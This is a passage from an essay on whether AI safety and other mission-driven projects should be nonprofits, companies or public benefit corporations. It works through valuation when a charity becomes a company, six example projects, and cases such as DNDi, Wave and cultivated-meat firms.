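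If later share sales shrink each stake by 30% and somebody then buys the company for $500 million, the charity gets $87.5 million to spend on research. The investors get $70 million, and the founders and staff get $192.5 million. If the charity had insisted on $5 million in cash, paid over several years, it would have received nothing from the sale. If the company fails, the shares are worth nothing, and the charity would have been better off with whatever cash it had collected by then.

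#### When the valuation is wrong

California health insurers show how badly a valuation can turn out. In the 1980s, several nonprofit health plans there became companies by paying a charity what the state accepted as their fair value. The table uses figures from the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Oppose Health Net’s For-Profit Plan*.

| Health plan | Paid to charity | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Inland Health Plan | $562,000 in 1985 | $37.5 million in 1986 |
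| FHP | $38.6 million in 1985 | $150 million in 1986 |
| HEALS | $2.1 million in 1987 | $7.5 million in 1990 |

Inland's yearly revenue was $18 million when it first proposed to pay $165,000, based on an accounting firm's valuation. According to a lawsuit, its managers and some other investors bought its shares for $15,000. FHP's executives owned 76% of their company when it went public, a stake worth $114 million.

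Critics of such deals picked these examples. Some of the increase may have come from later growth or access to investors' money, but growth is unlikely to explain why Inland's value rose 67-fold in about a year.

Charities have done better when outsiders challenged the price. Health Net first offered $127 million. The state settled on $300 million after rival insurers and consumer groups objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Is Still Enmeshed in Court Battles* (1993). A new charitable foundation also got 80% of the shares in Health Net's parent company, without voting rights. Blue Cross of California's conversion left two foundations with more than $4 billion, Governing reported.

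#### Why research is harder to price

An early research idea is harder to value than a health plan, which has customers, accounts and rivals who might bid for it. The California Attorney General's *Corporations Code* excerpt on health facilities defines fair market value as the most likely price in an open, competitive market with well-informed buyers and sellers. An early idea has no such market. The engineers may be the only people who know how to use their method, so their company could be the only serious bidder.

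Small changes in a valuer's guess can therefore greatly change the charity's share. If the method had a 5% chance of success instead of 10%, it would be worth $2.5 million and the charity would get an eighth of the company. At 20% it would be worth $10 million and the charity would get half. The valuer has to rely on the engineers to explain the technology, and the engineers gain if the estimate is low.

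A valuation also covers only what the charity owns. Investors valued the company at $16 million before adding their own money, and the method accounted for $5 million of that. Most of the other $11 million was for the team, whose skills and reputation donors had helped to build. But a charity can't sell its employees, who are free to leave. If it has published all its methods, as its donors probably wanted, a buyer may also pay very little for them because anyone can use them.

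Donors might not mind, since they gave the money to reduce risks from AI and a company may reduce them more. But that defence is weak if donors hear it only after the sale. A donor who funds an early idea could ask that the charity take at least part of the price in shares, and that directors without a stake choose the valuer.

### Which form to start with

Founders often don't know whether anyone will pay for their work. Kat Woods advises them to try a nonprofit first, mainly because customers distort an organisation's aims more than grantmakers do. If the engineers follow this advice and banks turn out to want the software, they lose time. The company in the earlier example served 25 banks in its first year and 55 in its third. If the engineers spent two years as a charity first, they might serve only about 25 banks in the third year.

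They would also have to give the charity a quarter of the company. This is a large loss for the founders but a much smaller one for the mission, because the charity can spend its share on safety research. Apollo and Elicit both raised money after starting as nonprofits, so the move is possible. We know less about nonprofits that tried this and failed, because they had less reason to announce it.

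In the discussion of Manifund's guide, which Carol mostly wrote, a co-author argued for the opposite rule, that new organisations should be companies by default. If forming a company turns out to be a mistake, the founders can correct it easily while they own all the shares, but not once they have taken $4 million from investors, who can insist that the company look for another product.

The product they find could also do harm. A commenter on Woods's essay *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, replying to the complaint that new nonprofits usually achieve nothing, argued that the most common result for an AI safety company was probably to make human extinction slightly more likely. The commenter offered no data, but if this is even partly right, wrongly starting a company is a worse mistake than wrongly starting a charity.

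Hobbhahn suggests postponing the choice. A funder would pay for about six months of exploration, and the money would later count as a donation if the team formed a nonprofit or buy shares if it formed a PBC. For example, if the engineers got $300,000 on these terms and started a company worth $20 million, the funder might get 1.5% of it. A wrong first guess would use up at most $300,000 and six months.

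In six months, the engineers may learn whether banks will buy the software, but not whether selling it to them reduces extreme risks. Hobbhahn's case for safety products requires that they both sell and reduce those risks. A funder who gets shares only if the team forms a company also has a reason to focus on sales. The engineers could guard against this by agreeing in advance on what would justify forming a company, such as two AI developers paying for the sabotage detector.

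Hobbhahn lists several programmes that come close to his proposal, including Seldon Lab. But Seldon Lab required Luthien to be a for-profit, so founders should check whether a programme lets them delay choosing a form. They should also check who will own what they make in the meantime. If they take a grant through a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor will normally own what they make, and any company they form will have to buy it. If they own it themselves, they can still give it to a charity or put it into a company.

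## Choosing a form: six projects worked through

Founders who compare legal forms often start with money, because a company can raise so much more of it. But then every expensive project looks like a company, even if its customers want something different from what the founders set out to do. It is better to ask about the payers first and the capital later:

1. Who benefits, and can any of them pay? If nobody can cover the cost of the work, it needs donors and usually a nonprofit.
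2. Would serving those payers pull the work away from its purpose? If so, the founders need other payers or a form that lets them turn customers down.
3. Must outsiders trust the findings? If so, the organisations under examination shouldn't choose or pay the people who examine them.
4. Does the work need more capital than donors will give? If so, it needs a company, perhaps with a nonprofit above it. If not, a nonprofit can charge whoever is able to pay.
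5. How costly would a later change be? A team that can't yet answer the questions above should put off the choice or pick the form that is easier to leave.
6. Who should be able to overrule the founders? This affects who sits on a nonprofit's board, and whether a company needs mission directors.

Manifund ends its guide with the same first question, whether anyone can pay. It advises founders to consider taking the money if someone can, and to rely on donations only if nobody can. This advice is too hasty when the people who can pay want something that doesn't serve the project's goal.

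Manifund also lists work that fits a nonprofit better: research for publication, work for those who can't pay, watchdogs, projects that can't grow, and public advocacy. The list is a useful check, but the questions lead to a different answer for some projects that can't grow. Two people who test hospitals' AI systems may never need to hire anyone else, but if hospitals will pay for the tests that matter, the pair can run a small company without investors.

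Founders also need a rough idea of how much donors will give. *Consider starting a for-profit company instead* argues that it is extremely difficult to sustain a nonprofit budget above $30 million a year, enough for about 150 people. Universities and hospitals spend far more, but they have fees and government money. The limit is more plausible for groups that depend on donations, though even for them it may be rising, since Redwood's grant alone was $36 million.

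The table shows which form suits each of the six projects. How hard it would be to change form later and who can overrule the founders both affect how a team should carry out its choice, but neither decides the form for any of the six.

| Project | Form | Question that settles it | Fact that would reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical alignment research | Nonprofit | Can anyone who benefits pay? | A funder promises a large prize for the result |
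| Evaluator of frontier AI companies | Nonprofit that takes none of their money | Must outsiders trust the findings? | An independent fund chooses and pays the evaluators |
| Monitoring software for AI agents | PBC with a mission director | Would the payers pull the work away? | Too few AI developers will pay to detect sabotage |
| Training fellowship for researchers | Nonprofit that charges some fees | Does it need more capital than donors will give? | Software can teach the course to many thousands of people |
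| Health service for people too poor to pay | Nonprofit | Can anyone who benefits pay? | The service becomes cheap enough for patients to cover its cost |
| Replacement for farmed meat | Company, with a nonprofit for shared research | Does it need more capital than donors will give? | The product is too far from sale for investors to wait |

### Theoretical alignment research

Suppose four mathematicians want to prove that a certain way of training AI systems can't produce one that deceives its operators. Everybody would benefit from the proof, but once it was public any developer could use it without paying. The mathematicians need about $1.4 million a year, mostly for salaries. Donors can afford that, so a nonprofit fits the project. Manifund agrees that research for publication suits a nonprofit, and points out that some of the largest nonprofits are universities.

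An AI company might offer to buy the proof and keep it secret. That offer wouldn't be a reason for the mathematicians to form a company, because they want every developer to use the result.

A prize could be a reason. If a foundation promised $20 million for the proof and the team had a 10% chance of finding it, the prize would be worth $2 million on average, more than the cost of a year's work. Prizes suit theorems better than most safety research, because a foundation can state in advance what it wants and other mathematicians can check the proof.

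The project has no customers, so nobody outside it will notice if the work stalls. The board therefore needs at least one member who can follow the mathematics and is willing to tell the founders that they are stuck.

### An evaluator of frontier AI companies

The evaluator should be a nonprofit, so that no AI company can buy it. It also shouldn't depend on developers' fees, because the public has to trust its findings. AI developers can easily pay for evaluations, and many want them, so the evaluator would be a company if the only question were whether anyone could pay.

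Manifund agrees that a watchdog probably shouldn't take money from the AI companies it watches. It names METR among the groups with government contracts, which give an evaluator revenue without making it depend on a company it examines.

Fees can also draw an evaluator towards businesses with ordinary AI systems, as Hobbhahn warned. If five developers of dangerous models paid $1 million each and 500 businesses with ordinary systems paid $50,000 each, the businesses would pay $25 million in total, five times as much as the developers.

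In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Eric, who co-founded a recruiting company and left it to work on AI risk, expected an evaluation business to face competition from nonprofits that test models for free. He also suggested that checking companies' compliance with rules might become a separate business, and a larger one than testing for dangerous abilities. A company could reasonably check compliance while a nonprofit tested for dangerous abilities.

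The answer would change if developers paid into an independent fund like the one that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors, because a for-profit evaluator could then be honest without losing clients.

### Monitoring software for AI agents

The four engineers' software is the hardest of the six projects to choose a form for. Banks can pay for it and test it, but they mostly want to catch leaks, while the engineers care most about sabotage.

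If the engineers sold only a leak detector, somebody else would probably sell one anyway. Even before agents were in wide use, Eric counted quite a few startups that had raised roughly $50 million to $100 million to monitor machine-learning models and were adapting their products to language models. Established firms such as Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, already had the customers. He expected customers to monitor mostly mundane things.

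So the engineers should form a company only if it will also pay for the sabotage detector. In the earlier example, two AI developers would each pay $60,000 a year for the detector. If one engineer costs $300,000 a year, the detector loses $180,000. Three more developers paying the same price would cover that loss, and investors would have less reason to object. With only two customers, the engineers would have to defend the loss at every board meeting.

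If developers won't buy, a nonprofit with a grant of $300,000 a year could build the sabotage detector and leave the banks to Datadog. It would lose what the team learns from the banks' logs, but it wouldn't have to spend four engineers' time on leaks to fund one engineer's work on sabotage. The engineers have good reason to postpone the choice, as Hobbhahn suggests, until they know whether developers will buy.

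As a PBC, the company could reserve a board seat for a mission director and require a large majority vote before dropping its stated benefit. After OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman in 2023, Eric feared that unusual governance would make it hard for safety startups to raise money. But Apollo reserved seats for mission directors, and investors still offered it more money than it wanted.

### A training fellowship

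Most AI safety courses and fellowships are free for participants. Manifund suggests charging students fees, taking a share of their later income, or charging organisations that want to hire them. It names Inkhaven, BlueDot and MATS as examples of the training it means.

Sharing income is the riskiest option for the mission. Suppose a fellowship trains researchers, and each pays back 10% of two years' salary. Someone who earns $500,000 a year at an AI company pays $100,000, while someone who earns $150,000 at a nonprofit pays $30,000. The fellowship therefore earns $70,000 more when a fellow chooses the company. People disagree about where safety researchers do the most good, but the fellowship shouldn't have a financial reason to prefer one answer. Hiring fees have much the same effect if AI companies can pay more than nonprofits.

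A flat fee avoids this. If 30 of the 50 can afford $15,000 each, the fellowship gets $450,000 of the $2 million it needs, and donors pay the rest. Employers that send their own staff could pay the full $40,000.

The fellowship could do all this as a company, but investors would have little to offer it. Each additional fellow costs about as much as the last, and the supply of good mentors limits growth more than money does. But if a course taught by software cost $5 million to build and $50 per student to run, and 100,000 students paid $150 each, it would take in $15 million and cost $10 million in its first year. Investors would happily fund that, though such a course might not prepare many people for research.

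### Nonprofits that charge fees

Nonprofits can charge for their work, though founders sometimes assume they need a company to do so. Manifund, a nonprofit, mostly funds itself with a 5% fee on donations, and it acknowledges that charging customers gives a nonprofit some of a company's advantages. To cover $1 million of annual running costs from this fee, it would need to handle $20 million of donations a year.

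The fee suits Manifund because the people who pay it are among those Manifund is trying to help. If a fellowship charged only AI companies, its revenue would show whether those companies liked its graduates, but not whether the graduates made AI safer.

Even a good fee fails to reward some useful work. Manifund's 5% fee earns it $500 on a $10,000 donation and $50,000 on a $1 million donation, though the larger one probably doesn't take 100 times as much work. This gives the platform a reason to favour big donors. It also earns nothing by talking a donor out of a bad project. A nonprofit can ask other donors to pay for work that its fee discourages, such as helping small projects or checking for harm. Those donors may be more willing to subsidise a nonprofit than a company, because a nonprofit can't pay out the money it saves as profit.

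This arrangement works best when the project is cheap to start and can grow slowly. A nonprofit that needs $20 million before its first sale can't get it from fees, and it has no shares to sell.

### A health service for people too poor to pay

Sleeping sickness is a deadly disease that affects some of the poorest people in Africa. In African Arguments' *A drug development model for the diseases the world forgot*, a member of the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) explains that commercial research tends to overlook such patients because drug companies don't expect to make much money from treating them. DNDi, a nonprofit, chooses diseases by need, even when a treatment won't make money.

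Malaysia's health ministry and public research institutes from Brazil, India, Kenya and France set up DNDi in 2003 with seed money from Médecins Sans Frontières' Nobel Peace Prize, according to Wikipedia's *Drugs for Neglected Diseases Initiative*. Several of these founders came from countries where the diseases are common, so they had reason to object if DNDi moved to easier problems.

By 2019 DNDi had developed eight new treatments, including fexinidazole, the first oral drug for sleeping sickness, as Health Policy Watch's *Eight New Treatments For World's Most Neglected Diseases* reported. Scientific American's *Busting the Billion-Dollar Myth* describes a DNDi staff member reaching a trial clinic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after eight hours in a jeep and a river crossing by canoe. The clinic needed refrigerators, generators and fuel before the trial could start. A pill is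 much easier to deliver in such places than a drug that needs a drip.

We can't tell how many of the eight treatments would exist without DNDi. But a company would have struggled to start, because investors could not expect anyone to buy the drugs. DNDi also wants to share its research as widely as possible and to develop drugs as public goods where it can (DNDi, 2019). A company would normally protect that knowledge from its competitors.

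#### Poor customers who can pay

Poor people may still be able to pay for a service. Wave, a company that lets people in Africa save and send money by phone, was started mainly to reduce poverty. Customers deposit and withdraw cash at small shops, so they don't need a bank account. In *We're Lincoln Quirk and Ben Kuhn from Wave, AMA*, co-founder Lincoln Quirk gave access to capital as the main reason to prefer a company. By 2020 Wave had raised tens of millions of dollars by selling shares and borrowed hundreds of millions, which its chief technology officer, Ben Kuhn, thought it could never have done as a nonprofit.

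Kuhn adds in *Why and how to start a for-profit company serving emerging markets* that investor pressure helped the mission by forcing Wave to improve its product and reach more people. For example, shops that handled mobile money often ran out of cash, so Wave began to predict how much each would need. Some traders could then buy and sell their stock twice as fast.

Wave became the largest mobile money provider in Senegal. According to EA Forum's *Wave*, Kuhn estimates that it saves people there more than $200 million a year, or about 1% of the country's GDP. This estimate comes from the company's own executive. Wave has continued to grow, and it gained a West African banking licence in 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Safaricom's M-Pesa Enters Ethiopia as Wave Secures a West African Bank Licence* (2026).

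Its form also has drawbacks. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good through for-profits* (2016) notes that Wave helps each user less because it has to charge. One commenter told Kuhn that startups rarely reach the very poorest, who may have no phone signal. He replied that many of Wave's customers had no smartphone and couldn't read. Both can be right, because a company can serve very poor people and still miss the poorest. Now that Wave is part of daily life in Senegal, journalists are asking who owns it. Ka's *Wave au sénégal* (2026) looks into its American founders and investors, who include the payments company Stripe. If those owners wanted higher fees, customers could switch to a competitor but couldn't vote against the increase.

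#### How common is work that nobody will pay for?

Quirk thinks ideas that suit a nonprofit are rare. He argues that somebody will usually pay for an idea once it creates enough value, which leaves nonprofits with the odd cases that create a lot of value but have no buyers. A commenter replied that if markets work well, businesses have already taken the ideas people will pay for, so only the odd cases are left.

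Kuhn answered that markets don't work that well. M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile money service, had obviously been a great business since about 2012, and years later no other country had an equally successful copy. He is probably right that good businesses go unbuilt, but that doesn't help with sleeping sickness. Neither argument shows whether a particular group will pay, so founders have to look at their own customers.

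The founders of a health service can compare the price patients can afford with the cost of treating them. Suppose a clinic spends $6 on each patient, and each patient can pay $2. With a million patients a year, it would lose $4 million a year. Investors can cover losses that growth will remove, but this clinic would lose more as it grew, so it would need a donor or a government to cover the difference. If a cheaper test cut the cost to $1.50 per patient, the clinic would make 50 cents on each and could become a company.

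### A replacement for farmed meat

Manifund lists animal welfare among the causes that are hard to turn into a business, because animals can't pay for help. But a business can sell meat substitutes to people who eat meat. Asked about nonprofits for animals, Quirk wrote, "I would prefer to start Beyond Meat", which makes plant-based burgers.

The questions differ most clearly from Manifund's list here. The beneficiaries don't have to pay for the product if it helps them whenever somebody else buys it. Shoppers want tasty, cheap meat, and a replacement that satisfies them spares animals even if the shoppers don't care about animals. But it has to replace farmed meat. A burger that appeals only to people who had already given up meat would earn money without helping many animals.

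#### Investors' money and its limits

Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells in expensive tanks, and donors were never likely to pay for the factories it needs. Companies that specialise in it have raised $3.4 billion since 2016, according to the Good Food Institute's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026). The institute itself is a nonprofit that supports alternatives to farmed meat. It started in 2016 with $540,000 from an animal protection charity, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Does Alternative Meat Need Philanthropy to Take It Beyond?* (2023).

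Most of the investors have since left. AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* puts annual funding at $989 million in 2021 and $82.6 million in 2025, a fall of 92%. Believer Meats had just finished a factory in North Carolina when it closed in December 2025 after struggling to raise more money (Harvey, 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*).

GOOD Meat was the first company to sell cultivated meat and raised almost $270 million. It broke ground on a $46 million plant in Singapore in 2022, but the plant never opened. Watson (2026), in *GOOD Meat's Singapore cultivated meat assets seized, set for auction*, reports that a court officer's agents will auction the unused equipment on December 15. GOOD Meat's parent company says it is now working on cheaper methods that will take longer.

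In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (2026), GFI's founder, Bruce Friedrich, blames the industry's troubles on scarce capital, slow regulators and bans in several American states, not on the science. He calculates that Mosa Meat, whose founder made the first cultivated burger for €250,000 in 2013, has cut its cost to about €8 a pound. But Friedrich has spent a decade promoting the industry, and a company's estimate of its costs is weaker evidence than a product in shops. An investor who talked to AgFunderNews thought cultivated bluefin tuna could succeed because the real fish is expensive and scarce, but that cultivated chicken made no sense unless costs fell dramatically, because conventional chicken sells for about a dollar a pound.

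Some of the surviving companies have turned to other customers. Upside Foods has started selling life science companies the liquid in which cells grow, and Ark Biotech, which was building tanks for cultivated meat, now sells software to drug makers. These sales may keep them in business until cultivated meat becomes profitable, or the companies may find that drug makers are better customers.

#### What the nonprofit could do

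SCiFi Foods spent four years and tens of millions of dollars developing cow cells that grow quickly in tanks, then closed in 2024. Its co-founder Joshua March explains in Good Food Institute's *Cultivated meat cell lines freed up for use by entire sector* (2025) that "our progress wasn't on the time-to-revenue required in today's VC market".

GFI bought some of the cells at auction and arranged for Tufts University to supply them first to academic researchers and later to companies. GFI estimates that a startup usually spends $2 million to $10 million developing such cells, so ten startups could save $20 million to $100 million. Here investors paid for the risky research and lost their money before a charity made it public, whereas donors paid for the work at Apollo and Elicit before investors bought in when the two became companies.

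If a nonprofit had developed the cells from the start, every company could have used them sooner. But donors would have had to give tens of millions of dollars for one set of cells, and GFI put only $3.5 million into open research on all alternative proteins in 2025, according to Normand. Even in that poor year for fundraising, cultivated meat companies raised $73.9 million from investors.

A founder with a product close to sale should therefore form a company. A founder who still needs six years of research should work out who will pay in the fourth year, when early investors may want to see sales. Governments are one possible source, since a research centre doesn't have to sell a product before its next round of funding. China and South Korea both invested in research centres for cultivated meat in 2025.
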